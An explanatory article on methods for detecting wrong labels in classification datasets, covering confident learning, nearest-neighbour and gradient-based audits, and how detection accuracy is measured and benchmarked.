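The counts form a matrix *C*, with a row for each recorded label *i* and a column for each probable true class *j*. Diagonal entries count labels that appear correct, and the rest count suspected errors.

**The estimated joint distribution.** Because the matrix leaves some examples out, the method scales up each row to match the number of examples with that label. If *N*ᵢ examples have the label *i* and the dataset has *N* examples in total, the estimated share of the dataset with recorded label *i* and true class *j* is:

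*Q*ᵢⱼ = (*C*ᵢⱼ / sum of row *i*) × *N*ᵢ / *N*

Suppose CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images labelled "automobile", and the method counts 3,600 of them as automobiles and 400 as trucks, leaving out 1,000. A tenth of the counted images appear to be trucks, so the method estimates that 500 of the 5,000 are mislabelled trucks, or 1 per cent of the whole dataset. Adding up the estimates for every combination of label and different true class gives the estimated overall noise rate, so the user does not have to supply it.

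**The pruning rules.** Northcutt and colleagues consider five ways of choosing which examples to remove. Applied to the 5,000 images labelled "automobile", they work as follows:

| Rule | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| Simple disagreement | Every image for which another class is the most probable |
| Count matrix | The 400 images counted as trucks |
| Prune by class | The 500 images with the lowest probability of "automobile" |
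| Prune by noise rate | The 500 images for which the probability of "truck" exceeds that of "automobile" by the most |
| Combined | The images that both pruning rules select |

Simple disagreement is a baseline that does not use the class thresholds. Among images labelled "automobile", prune by class can select one that looks like a frog, since it considers only how improbable "automobile" is, while prune by noise rate specifically selects those that look like trucks. Northcutt and colleagues use the count matrix by default. After removing the flagged examples, they give more weight in training to classes that have lost many examples.

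Confident learning assumes that the chance of each labelling error depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. Northcutt and colleagues prove that under this assumption it can find every error exactly, even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The main requirement is that inaccuracies never move a probability to the wrong side of its threshold. The proof also requires that no example reaches the thresholds of two classes at once, and that each label is more common among examples that truly belong to its class than among those of any other class. If every class has the same error rate, the last condition fails at the tipping point for symmetric noise and at 50 per cent for pairflip noise.

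The front-view trucks break the assumption because they are far more likely to be mislabelled than other trucks. Suppose the model is certain and correct about every other image in CIFAR-10. The thresholds are then about 0.94 for "automobile" and 0.92 for "truck". Each front-view truck has probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33 for these classes, so it reaches neither threshold and does not enter the matrix. The method therefore estimates that the dataset contains no errors, and the rules that use the matrix flag nothing. Simple disagreement does worse, because it flags the 500 front-view trucks with correct labels.

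### Neighbours and class averages

A detector can also compare examples directly, without a classifier's predictions. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, so these methods usually compare lists of numbers, called features, taken from an intermediate layer of a neural network. Images with similar content should have similar features. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

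**The neighbour score.** Dey and Islam find the *k* examples most similar to example *i* and calculate how many have a different label:

Neighbour score = (number of the *k* neighbours with a label other than *ỹ*ᵢ) / *k*

If 17 of the truck photograph's 20 nearest neighbours have a label other than "automobile", its score is 0.85. A natural threshold is 0.5, so that a label is flagged when most neighbours have a different one. With 20 neighbours there are only 21 possible scores, so many examples tie. Dey and Islam found hundreds of examples tied at the maximum score in one dataset, and a detector that can flag only a few would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

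*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) sets out two assumptions behind this kind of comparison. The first is that an example and its neighbours nearly always belong to the same true class, and the second is that their labels are all equally likely to be wrong. If both hold, the neighbours' labels can be treated as repeated attempts to label the same example. The paper's simpler method takes the most common label among the neighbours and flags the example if its own label differs. Using more neighbours (a larger *k*) makes the vote less vulnerable to chance, but the added neighbours are less similar to the example and may belong to other classes.

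A vote is most likely to fail when two labels are almost equally common among the neighbours. Zhu and colleagues' second method therefore ranks all the examples that share a recorded label by both the support for that label and how the remaining votes are divided. Suppose 40 per cent of one example's neighbours agree with its label and the other 60 per cent all share one different label. A second example has only 34 per cent agreement, but the remaining votes are split evenly between two other labels. Agreement alone would make the second example more suspect, even though its label is the most common one among its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues instead divide the agreement by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the vote shares. This gives 0.55 for the first example and 0.59 for the second, so the first is now more suspect.

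This method estimates the noise rate for each recorded label from how often neighbouring examples have the same label, then uses that rate to decide how many examples to flag. If it estimates that 10 per cent of the 5,000 "automobile" labels are wrong, it flags the 500 lowest-ranked examples with that label. Like confident learning, it does not require the user to know the noise rate.

The vote should fail when errors are concentrated among similar examples. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) derives the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification from the mix of labels around each example, and concludes that resistance to noise depends on how concentrated the errors are. The front-view trucks can satisfy both of Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, because their neighbours are other front-view trucks and all have the same two-thirds chance of being mislabelled. But most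 of the neighbours' labels are wrong, so the vote flags the correct labels.

A detector can reduce this problem by using examples beyond the immediate neighbourhood. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen et al., 2026) combines the neighbour check with a classifier trained only on examples that are probably labelled correctly. Examples that pass join the training set for the next round, and the rest remain suspect. The classifier can learn from examples across the dataset, but labelling errors that enter its training set early may affect later rounds.

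**The class-average score.** Dey and Islam also compare each example with the average features of every class. They scale the example's features and the averages to length one and compute:

Class-average score = (highest similarity to any class average) − (similarity to the average of the recorded class)

If the truck photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to the truck average and 0.50 to the automobile average, its score is 0.30. An example most similar to its recorded class has a score of zero.

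The averages have to use recorded labels, so labelling errors distort them. If a third of the images labelled "automobile" were trucks like this one, the photograph's similarity to the automobile average would rise to about 0.60, ignoring the effect of rescaling, and its score would fall to 0.20. As one remedy, Dey and Islam calculate a provisional average, discard the 20 per cent of the class furthest from it, and average the rest. This helps only if the mislabelled examples are among those discarded.

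Class averages and neighbours have different weaknesses. A class average might still reveal the mislabelled front-view trucks, because most of the images used to compute the truck average are correctly labelled trucks seen from other angles. Class averages work less well when a class contains several very different kinds of example, because the average may resemble none of them, and a rare but correctly labelled kind may be closer to the average of another class.

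**Features learned from wrong labels.** Both scores depend on where the features come from. When a network trains on an image of a truck labelled "automobile", it adjusts its features to make that label easier to predict, which moves the truck closer to the automobiles. After enough training, the truck's nearest neighbours may be actual automobiles, whose labels match the truck's wrong one. The neighbour test then misses the error, because it measures similarity using features the network learned partly from that wrong label.

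Dey and Islam tested this explanation by applying the same neighbour score to three sets of features. The first came from a network trained on labels that an attacker had altered, the second from a network of the same design trained on the correct labels, and the third from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any of these labels. The score worked far better with the second and third sets than with the first. The problem therefore came from learning the features with corrupted labels, not from the neighbour test or the network's design.

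Fixed features from a public model avoid this problem, but they still have to distinguish the classes. A model that represents cats and dogs similarly will give them mixed neighbourhoods even if every label is correct. Tables of measurements may not need such a model because, as Zhu and colleagues note, their columns can already serve as features.

### The label-swap audit

Someone who takes over a trained model may have its training data but no record of how its predictions changed during training. The model may also have memorised the wrong labels, which makes its loss and features unreliable for finding them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector for this situation. It uses gradients, which training also uses to update the network's weights. An example's gradient describes how a small change to each weight would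 change the loss on that example.

**Normalised gradients.** Li and colleagues calculate the gradient for each example and label using selected layers in the network's last four blocks. They then divide the absolute value of each number by the sum of the absolute values, and call the result the gradient allocation. For example, if the gradient for three weights is −0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the absolute values add up to 0.10 and the allocation is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The allocation shows how the example's effect is distributed over the weights, but not how large the effect is.

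**The swap.** The audit next averages the allocations of all the examples with each recorded label. For example *i* and a label *y*, it calculates a margin:

*m*ᵢ(*y*) = (similarity to the average for *y*) − (highest similarity to the average for any other class)

The allocation changes with the label, because the label is part of the loss. Suppose that under the recorded label "automobile", the truck photograph's allocation has a similarity of 0.70 to the automobile average and 0.74 to the truck average, the closest of the other classes. The margin is −0.04. The audit then recalculates the gradient as if the label were "truck". If the new allocation has a similarity of 0.90 to the truck average and 0.65 to the next closest, the margin is 0.25. Because this is higher than the margin under the recorded label, the audit flags the example and proposes "truck" as the correction.

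The rule compares two numbers for the same example, so it needs no threshold. It leaves each example out of the average for its own recorded class, so it never compares an example with itself. The main setting is which layers to use.

**Why memorisation does not hide the error.** Write ∇ for a gradient with respect to the chosen weights. For the cross-entropy loss with label *y*:

∇loss = (sum of *p*(*c*) ∇*z*(*c*) over all classes *c*) − ∇*z*(*y*)

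= −(1 − *p*(*y*)) × [∇*z*(*y*) − (sum of *r*(*c*) ∇*z*(*c*) over the other classes)]

where *r*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) / (1 − *p*(*y*)). The second line simply takes out a common factor. That factor, 1 − *p*(*y*), multiplies every number in the gradient, so dividing by the total cancels it.

Memorisation drives *p*(*y*) towards 1 and the factor towards zero. In the table of logits above, the probability of "automobile" rises from 4.7 per cent in the first epoch to 98.2 per cent in the fourth, so the factor falls from 0.953 to 0.018. This alone makes the gradient about 53 times smaller. A detector that measures the size of the gradient would therefore rate the memorised label as barely suspect, but the shrinkage does not affect the allocation.

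The gradient for the alternative label, "truck", does not shrink in the same way. The model has memorised "automobile", so it gives "truck" a low probability, and 1 − *p*(truck) stays close to 1. The gradient is then mainly the difference between the gradients of the "truck" and "automobile" logits, which memorisation does not reduce to zero.

The proof concerns only the size of the gradient. It does not guarantee that the part in square brackets still points to the true class, since the weights it depends on also change during training. Li and colleagues expect that it does because a layer's gradient combines the layer's input, which depends on the content of the image, with an error signal that depends on the label. The gradient for a truck labelled "automobile" combines truck content with an automobile error signal, so it fully matches neither class. Changing the label to "truck" makes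 the two consistent. The audit uses four blocks rather than only the last one because memorisation alters the earlier layers less than the final features.

The audit has the most difficulty with classes that are easy to confuse. If trucks and automobiles produce similar layer inputs and error signals, swapping their labels changes the margin very little. Li and colleagues found that most of the errors the audit missed were between such classes. Early in training, the audit can also flag correct labels that the model has not yet learned.

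The class averages also depend on the recorded labels. Scattered errors have a limited effect on them. Li and colleagues found that the swap could still work when most labels in each class were wrong, provided the errors were spread over many classes. But if most of the examples labelled "automobile" were trucks, the automobile average would mainly describe trucks, and the audit would probably accept the trucks' wrong labels.

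## Measuring detection accuracy

Researchers use "detection accuracy" for several quantities, and a detector can score well on one and poorly on another. Lian and colleagues (2025) use it for the share of wrong labels that the detector finds. Elsewhere it means the share of all labels, right and wrong, that the detector judges correctly. *Do-AIQ* (Lian, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports detection accuracy without giving a formula.

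### One detector, several measures

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and 1,000 of them have wrong labels. A detector flags 90 per cent of the wrong labels and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the right ones:

| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,100 | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The next table shows the common measures calculated from these counts. It also shows them for the same detector on a dataset with only 100 wrong labels, and for two useless detectors on the original dataset.

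| Measure | Definition | 1,000 wrong labels | 100 wrong labels | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Correct decisions / all examples | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Recall | Wrong labels flagged / all wrong labels | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Wrong labels missed / all wrong labels | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | Right labels flagged / all right labels | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
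| Precision | Wrong labels flagged / all flagged labels | 50% | 8.3% | undefined | 10% |

The detector's overall accuracy is 90 per cent, the same as flagging nothing. On the dataset with 100 wrong labels, flagging nothing would be more accurate than the detector, at 99 per cent. When most labels are right, high overall accuracy is easy to achieve because it mostly counts right labels left unflagged.

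This problem also arises with real errors. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, tested detectors on images of Roman numerals whose labels they had checked by hand. Confident learning's combined pruning rule had a higher overall accuracy than the simple-disagreement baseline (87.1 against 85.2 per cent) but a much lower recall (11 against 62 per cent). The published figures imply that about 13 per cent of the labels were wrong, so flagging nothing would have had an accuracy of about 87 per cent, higher than that of the baseline, which found most of the errors.

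Recall has the opposite weakness, since flagging everything gives a perfect score. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that does nearly this. The datasets record the position and class of each object in a picture, and their most common error is an unlabelled object. This detector, the simplest in the paper, flagged every object that a model predicted but the annotations did not contain. It found 98 to 100 per cent of the errors on four datasets, but only 0.4 to 2 per cent of its flags were correct.

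Precision shows how much of a reviewer's time goes on false alarms, but it depends heavily on the noise rate. If *r* is the noise rate, *R* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

Precision = *rR* / (*rR* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With 100 wrong labels, the detector finds 90 of them and flags 990 of the 9,900 correct labels, so its precision is 90/1,080, or 8.3 per cent. It distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones as well as before, but the dataset has fewer wrong labels to find and more correct ones to flag by mistake. Precision measured on a dataset with 40 per cent noise is therefore a poor guide to precision on a dataset with 1 per cent.

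Precision and recall also change if a researcher calculates them for the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. *Assessing the Quality of the Datasets by Identifying Mislabeled Samples* (Pulastya, Nuti and colleagues, 2021) defines precision as the share of kept labels that are correct, and recall as the share of correct labels that are kept. On MNIST with 10 per cent random errors, one comparison method scored 0.9 on both, with an overall accuracy of 82.3 per cent. Deleting a tenth of the data at random would score about the same, since 90 per cent of the remaining labels would be correct, 90 per cent of the correct labels would remain, and the overall accuracy would be 82 per cent. But it would find only 10 per cent of the wrong labels. The paper's own detector scored 0.99 on both measures in the same test, which is far better than chance even though the scores are only 0.09 higher.

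### Measures of the whole ranking

All the measures above depend on where the user sets the threshold. Two others assess how well the detector ranks the examples across all thresholds.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

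The counts in the worked example show only that the AUROC is between 0.81 and 0.99. For a random pair of one wrong and one right label, there is an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the detector flags only the wrong one and so ranks the pair correctly. There is a 1 per cent chance that it flags only the right one and so ranks the pair incorrectly. In the other 18 per cent of cases it flags both or neither, and the order depends on their exact scores, which the counts don't include.

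AUROC does not depend on the noise rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies the detection of faulty actions by language models, recommends it for this reason when comparing models that make errors at different rates. But a detector can therefore have the same AUROC on a dataset where half its flags are correct as on one where 8 per cent are.

The area under the precision-recall curve, often called average precision, depends on the share of labels that are wrong. It averages precision over every level of recall as the threshold falls. Random scores give an area equal to the noise rate, so an area of 0.30 is three times the chance level when 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and thirty times when 100 are. The area also depends on which labels count as the target. With 10 per cent noise, random scores give about 0.90 when right labels are the target and 0.10 when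 wrong ones are. *STEP* (2026), which evaluates ways of predicting whether a language model's answer is correct, reports one area for correct answers and another for incorrect ones.

Both areas under the curve include thresholds that nobody would use. Someone who can check only 100 labels out of a million cares only about the top of the ranking. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), an experiment on choosing which examples to label, omits AUROC because it averages over false positive rates that may not match actual use. One alternative it reports is recall at false positive rates fixed in advance, between 1 and 10 per cent. If 9,000 labels are correct, a false positive rate limit of 1 per cent allows 90 false alarms.

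Kuan and Mueller measure accuracy at the top of the ranking with lift, which is the precision among the highest-ranked examples divided by the noise rate. They compare two scores on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels taken from the web. Self-confidence treats a label as suspect if the classifier gives it a low probability. Entropy ignores the label and measures how uncertain the classifier is about the photograph.

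| Measure on Food-101N | Self-confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Lift among the top 100 | 4.99 | 5.37 |
| Lift when the number flagged equals the number of wrong labels | 3.80 | 2.81 |

About 18.4 per cent of the labels were wrong, so the lifts in the second row correspond to about 92 wrong labels among the top 100 for self-confidence and 99 for entropy. Entropy was therefore better for a reviewer checking only 100 photographs, despite its much lower AUROC. Self-confidence was clearly better for finding most of the errors, with a recall of about 70 per cent against 52 per cent for entropy (last row). The defence with the higher AUROC can also be the worse one against planted labels.

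Lift among the top 100 cannot distinguish between scores whose top 100 labels are all wrong. Wei and colleagues combined human labels for CIFAR-10 by majority vote, and 9.01 per cent of the resulting labels were wrong. On these labels, five of Kuan and Mueller's seven scores had a lift of 11.10. This is the highest possible value, because 11.10 × 9.01 per cent is 100 per cent, so all of the top 100 labels were wrong for each of the five scores.

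### A budget equal to the noise rate

In their October 2025 benchmark, Pickler and colleagues have each detector flag exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, then compare the detectors' false negative rates. In the worked example, each detector would flag 1,000 examples, or 10 per cent of the dataset.

Precision and recall are always equal at this budget, because the number of flags equals the number of wrong labels. Precision divides the number of wrong labels flagged by the first total, and recall divides it by the second. If 800 of 1,000 flags are correct, precision and recall are both 80 per cent and the FNR is 20 per cent. The other 200 flags are false alarms, which leaves 200 wrong labels unflagged. Because the budget is fixed, a detector cannot improve its result by flagging more or fewer examples.

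Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert corrects every wrong label the detector flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is then the share of the original wrong labels that remain after cleaning. If 10 per cent of a dataset's labels are wrong and the FNR is 20 per cent, 2 per cent of the labels would still be wrong after cleaning. Real experts make mistakes, but Pickler and colleagues argue that this would not change which detector performs best, as long as the mistakes do not depend on the detector.

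A curve of FNR against budget shows the results of spending more or less effort. An ideal detector flags only wrong labels until none are left, while a random one finds errors in proportion to the number of examples it flags. For a budget *b* and a noise rate *r*:

Ideal FNR = 1 − *b*/*r* while *b* is below *r*, and 0 afterwards

Random FNR = 1 − *b*

| Budget (noise rate 10%) | Ideal detector's FNR | Random detector's FNR |
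|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Useful detectors fall between the two. A budget equal to the noise rate is a natural point for comparison because it is the smallest budget at which a perfect result is possible.

The main objection is that, in ordinary use, nobody knows the noise rate. If the true rate is 10 per cent, even with an ideal detector, a user who guesses 5 per cent will miss at least half of the errors, and one who guesses 20 per cent will find that at least half of the flags are false alarms. The benchmark's figures therefore show how well a detector ranks examples at a well-chosen budget, but not whether it helps the user choose that budget, which is difficult in practice.

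### Tied scores

The detector in the worked example flags 1,800 examples, so it has to drop 800 to meet a budget of 1,000. If it gives each example its own score, it can keep the 1,000 most suspicious. But if its only outputs are "flag" and "do not flag", all 1,800 are tied. Choosing 1,000 at random would include about 500 wrong labels, so the FNR would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. That result comes partly from the budget, which excludes nearly half of the flagged examples.

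A score with only a few possible values causes a milder version of the same problem. CTRL, one of the detectors in Pickler and colleagues' benchmark, divides training into a few periods and groups examples by how their loss changes in each. An example's score is the number of periods in which it falls into a high-loss group. On CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent symmetric noise, CTRL had an FNR of 11.9 per cent at a budget equal to the noise rate. The logit margin calculated from average probabilities, which gives a nearly continuous ranking, had an FNR of 5.7 per cent.

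Pickler and colleagues then repeated the comparison with both detectors flagging the number of examples that CTRL flags by its own rule, so CTRL had no ties to break. Both had an FNR of 13.1 per cent. They were equally good at finding the most obvious errors, and differed only at the larger budget, where CTRL had to select from examples it could barely rank.

Ties do not explain every such difference. Pickler and colleagues ran the same check on confident learning's prune-by-class rule with 20 per cent pairflip noise. The rule missed 13.6 per cent of the wrong labels, while the margin score missed 1.5 per cent with the same number of flags. A fair comparison needs both tests, because a user who can review only a fixed number of labels has to break ties, while a user who accepts the detector's own flags does not.

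Ties also affect AUROC. If AUROC is defined strictly as the chance that a wrong label scores higher than a correct one, the yes-or-no detector in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.81. The usual convention counts each tie as half a success. Because 18 per cent of pairs are tied, this adds 0.09 and gives 0.90.

### Choosing a threshold without known errors

A detector can rank labels well and still miss most of the wrong ones if its threshold is in the wrong place. Li and colleagues showed this with networks that had memorised the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40 per cent of which were wrong. They measured how much closer each image's features were to the average for its recorded class than to the average for any other class. The natural threshold for this score is zero, since a negative value means that another class fits better. For one network, the score had an AUROC of 0.84,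 but the threshold of zero found only 7 per cent of the wrong labels. Memorisation had raised the scores of nearly all the wrong labels above zero, although most were still lower than the scores of correct labels. A threshold above zero would have found more of them, but there was no way to tell from the scores where to set it.

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* that confident learning favours precision so strongly over recall that it leaves many wrong labels unflagged, particularly when label noise has made the classifier less accurate. Their detector, which they tested on medical images, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and compares how likely an image's features are under its recorded class and under the alternative class. The threshold is therefore a likelihood ratio, which is easier to interpret than an arbitrary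 score, but the user still has to choose it.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by using the known errors to pick the best threshold. Penquitt and colleagues report precision and recall at the threshold that maximises the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The detector in the worked example has an F1 of 64 per cent, while flagging everything gives an F1 of 18 per cent. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, Penquitt and colleagues' best detector had a precision of 57 per cent and a recall of 62 per cent at this threshold. Choosing the threshold this way requires knowing which labels are wrong, so users who don't know should expect a lower F1.

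In practice, the threshold has to come from other evidence, such as the invented extra class that Pleiss and colleagues use or confident learning's estimate of the number of errors. Kuan and Mueller describe a simpler approach, in which a reviewer checks a few labels from different parts of the ranking. If 40 out of 50 labels are wrong in one range of scores and 5 out of 50 in the next, the reviewer can decide whether finding one error in every ten labels is worth the time. The reviewer can also work down the list until time runs out.

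Precision is much easier to measure with these checks than recall. In the worked example, half of the 1,800 flagged labels are wrong, and a random sample of 100 would give a reasonable estimate of that share. The 100 missed errors are among the 8,200 unflagged examples. A random sample of 200 unflagged examples would contain between zero and five errors about 19 times in 20. Scaled up to all 8,200, the estimate of missed errors could range from 0 to 205, and the estimate of recall from 100 down to 81 per cent.

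### Estimating the noise rate

Some users mainly want to know how many labels are wrong, for example to decide whether to accept a batch from a labelling company. The obvious estimate is the share of examples that the detector flags. Li and colleagues give the relation between this estimate and the true noise rate:

Estimated noise rate = true noise rate × recall / precision

By definition, recall times the number of wrong labels gives the number of correct flags, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of flags. In the worked example, the estimate is 10 per cent × 0.9/0.5, or 18 per cent. With only 100 wrong labels, the same detector's estimate would be 10.8 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

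The share of examples that a detector flags is an accurate estimate of the noise rate whenever the detector's recall equals its precision, even if both are low. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled, a detector that flags 1,000 examples, only 500 of them correctly, still gives the right noise rate of 10 per cent, because its 500 false alarms offset the 500 errors it missed. An accurate estimate does not therefore show that the detector has found the right examples.

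Li and colleagues' results on Food-101N show how far the two can diverge:

| Food-101N (true noise rate 19.2%) | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated noise rate | 19.8% | 13.1% |
| Precision | 46% | 74% |
| Recall implied by the relation above | about 48% | about 50% |
| AUROC | 0.891 | 0.876 |

Confident learning's estimate was almost exactly right, although more than half of the labels it flagged were correct. The audit found slightly more of the wrong labels with a third fewer flags, but its estimate was much too low. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC, so which method looks better depends on the measure used.

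An estimate of the share of wrong labels can be useful even if it is too low, provided the detector's precision is high. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the audit flagged 28.9 per cent of the examples with a precision of 97 per cent, so at least about 28 per cent of all the labels were wrong. The true figure was 39.4 per cent. A user can calculate this minimum for any detector by checking a random sample of its flags to estimate precision, then multiplying that precision by the share of examples flagged. In the worked example, 18 per cent × 0.5 gives a minimum of 9 per cent.

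A very low estimate of label errors is weaker evidence that the labels are good. Li and colleagues got an estimate of only 0.6 per cent when they counted how often a network's predictions differed from the labels it had memorised.

If the recall *R* and false positive rate *f* are known, a user can correct the estimate:

True noise rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)

For the worked example this gives (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), which is the correct 10 per cent. The user could measure *R* and *f* by adding artificial errors to a trusted sample, but the correction then works only if the detector finds real errors as easily as artificial ones. The correction is also unreliable when there are few errors, because a small mistake in *f* can be as large as the noise rate. Confident learning flagged 4.6 per cent of the labels in the original CIFAR-100, which Li and colleagues treated as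 clean, while the audit flagged 1.0 per cent. Neither method could reliably distinguish a clean dataset from one with 1 per cent noise unless the user knew the method's false positive rate very precisely.

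## Whether detection holds up across datasets, kinds of error and training choices

A detector's recall or AUROC measures its performance on one dataset, with one pattern of errors and one trained model. A user's data will differ, so a published figure is a good guide only if it stays about the same when these things change, or changes in a way the user can predict. Testing this requires many datasets whose wrong labels are already known, and how those labels were identified limits what each test can show.

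### Where the answer key comes from

Most experimenters corrupt trusted labels on purpose, so they know which labels are wrong except for any errors already in the data. Even a few of those existing errors can lower a good detector's score. Suppose CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong as often as Northcutt and colleagues found its test labels to be, at 0.54 per cent. Then 270 of the 50,000 would already be wrong, and about 216 of those would remain after the experimenter changed 20 per cent of all labels. A detector that flagged those 216 and 9,784 of the 10,000 changed labels would be right each time, but it would be scored as making 216 false alarms and missing 216 errors, an FNR of 2.2 per cent. A more serious weakness is that the deliberate errors may be unrealistic.

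Collecting many people's labels for the same image provides real mistakes and shows which images people find hard. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which records many people's answers for each picture, and labelled each picture with the answer of one person chosen at random. About 5 per cent of these labels were wrong. Of the wrong labels, 62 per cent were on pictures where fewer than 90 per cent of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10 per cent of the right labels. After a network had memorised its labels, the label-swap audit found 11 to 18 per cent of the errors on these harder pictures and 39 per cent of the other errors. However, the recorded true class is also least certain for the hardest pictures, because the annotators disagreed about them.

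Researchers usually have people check a sample of labels collected from the web. Clothing1M has about a million training photographs of clothes in 14 classes, but only about 24,000 have both a web label and a checked one. The checkers of Food-101N recorded only whether each label was right, so their records don't show which foods are mislabelled as which others.

Careful relabelling also misses objects. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four image datasets used to train object detectors. Paid workers drew a box around every object they could see, and at least 11 people then judged each object's class. Experts who reviewed a sample of street scenes from KITTI found that the original annotations missed 41.5 per cent of the visible objects and the new ones 11.6 per cent. For Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the figures were 11.1 and 3.8 per cent. If an algorithm that looks for label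 errors flags an object missing from both sets of annotations, the flag counts as a false alarm, so the algorithm's measured precision is somewhat too low.

### The October 2025 benchmark

For years, researchers tested each new detector on datasets they chose themselves. In *AQuA* (2023), Goswami, Sanil and colleagues objected that most methods had been tested on only a few image datasets, under widely varying procedures. They built a common test environment for images, text, time series and tables. Pickler and colleagues object similarly, and add that papers often compare a new detector with only one or two weak or poorly tuned alternatives.

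Their own benchmark has 17 scenarios. Six use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with pairflip noise at 20 per cent and symmetric noise at 20 and 50 per cent. Four use real errors, from Clothing1M, Food-101N and two versions of CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues' human relabelling of CIFAR-10. The other seven use tables of measurements with 20 per cent symmetric noise. The classifiers are a nine-layer network for the CIFAR images, the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 for Clothing1M and Food-101N, and small networks for the tables.

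Pickler and colleagues tuned each network for accuracy on a validation set with noisy labels. They trained it for a long time, noted the epoch when validation accuracy peaked, and retrained it from scratch for that many epochs. For the synthetic errors, they had first tuned the settings on clean labels, which a real user would not have.

The table gives the FNR on the image datasets at a budget equal to the noise rate. The first two detectors differ only in whether they average the network's probabilities or its logit margins over training.

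| Dataset and errors | Noise rate | Margin of average probabilities | Average logit margin | Loss at the last epoch | Confident learning (prune by class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 7% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 50% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, pairflip | 20% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 9% | 9% | 12% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 50% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
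| CIFAR-100, pairflip | 20% | 18% | 22% | 49% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 23% | 24% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 40% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28% | 29% | 32% | 45% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 35% | 38% | 44% | 43% |

The margin of average probabilities is the most consistent method. Other methods sometimes beat it, usually by less than 2 points, but its own leads are often much larger. On Food-101N, for example, the cross-entropy loss calculated from the same average probabilities missed 33 per cent of the errors, compared with 35 per cent for the margin, and Pickler and colleagues could not explain why.

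The choice of score matters most for pairflip noise on CIFAR-100. Each class has 500 training images, so with 20 per cent noise about 100 of the images with a given label are mislabelled. Under symmetric noise, roughly one comes from each of the 99 other classes, but under pairflip noise they all come from the same class, so a network can easily learn them as a second kind of example. It may then give the wrong label a moderate probability, which keeps the loss low. The margin still reflects the error because the true class usually remains more probable.

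On the tabular datasets, the same method's FNR ranged from about 0.3 per cent, for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, to 31 per cent, for classifying recordings of fetal heartbeats. Detection was generally better where the classifier was more accurate. Test accuracy was 99 per cent for the mushrooms and 79 per cent for the heartbeats. The heartbeat data have only 1,700 training examples, about 340 of them mislabelled, and the published spread of the FNR is more than 5 percentage points either way, so small differences on that dataset are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. On the image datasets the spread is mostly below half a point.

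An FNR for a whole dataset can also hide a class in which detection fails completely. In one of Clothing1M's classes, 149 labels were right and 1,185 were wrong, and most detectors did no better than chance. We would expect this from the tipping point, since a classifier trained on such labels has little basis for identifying the errors. The class holds roughly an eighth of all the wrong labels. If a detector flagged 38 per cent of its examples at random, matching the overall noise rate, it would miss about 730 errors, or about 8 points of the 28 per cent FNR. For such a class, having a person check every label would be more sensible than using a detector.

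### Human errors and synthetic errors

The benchmark's FNRs are mostly higher for real errors than for synthetic ones, partly because the noise rates differ. Suppose a detector ranks 2 per cent of the correct labels above most of the wrong ones. If the budget equals the noise rate, these false alarms would use up a fifth of it in a dataset with 9 per cent noise, but only 3 per cent of it in one with 40 per cent noise. The high FNR for the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N therefore does not show that those errors are harder to recognise than the errors in the noisiest version.

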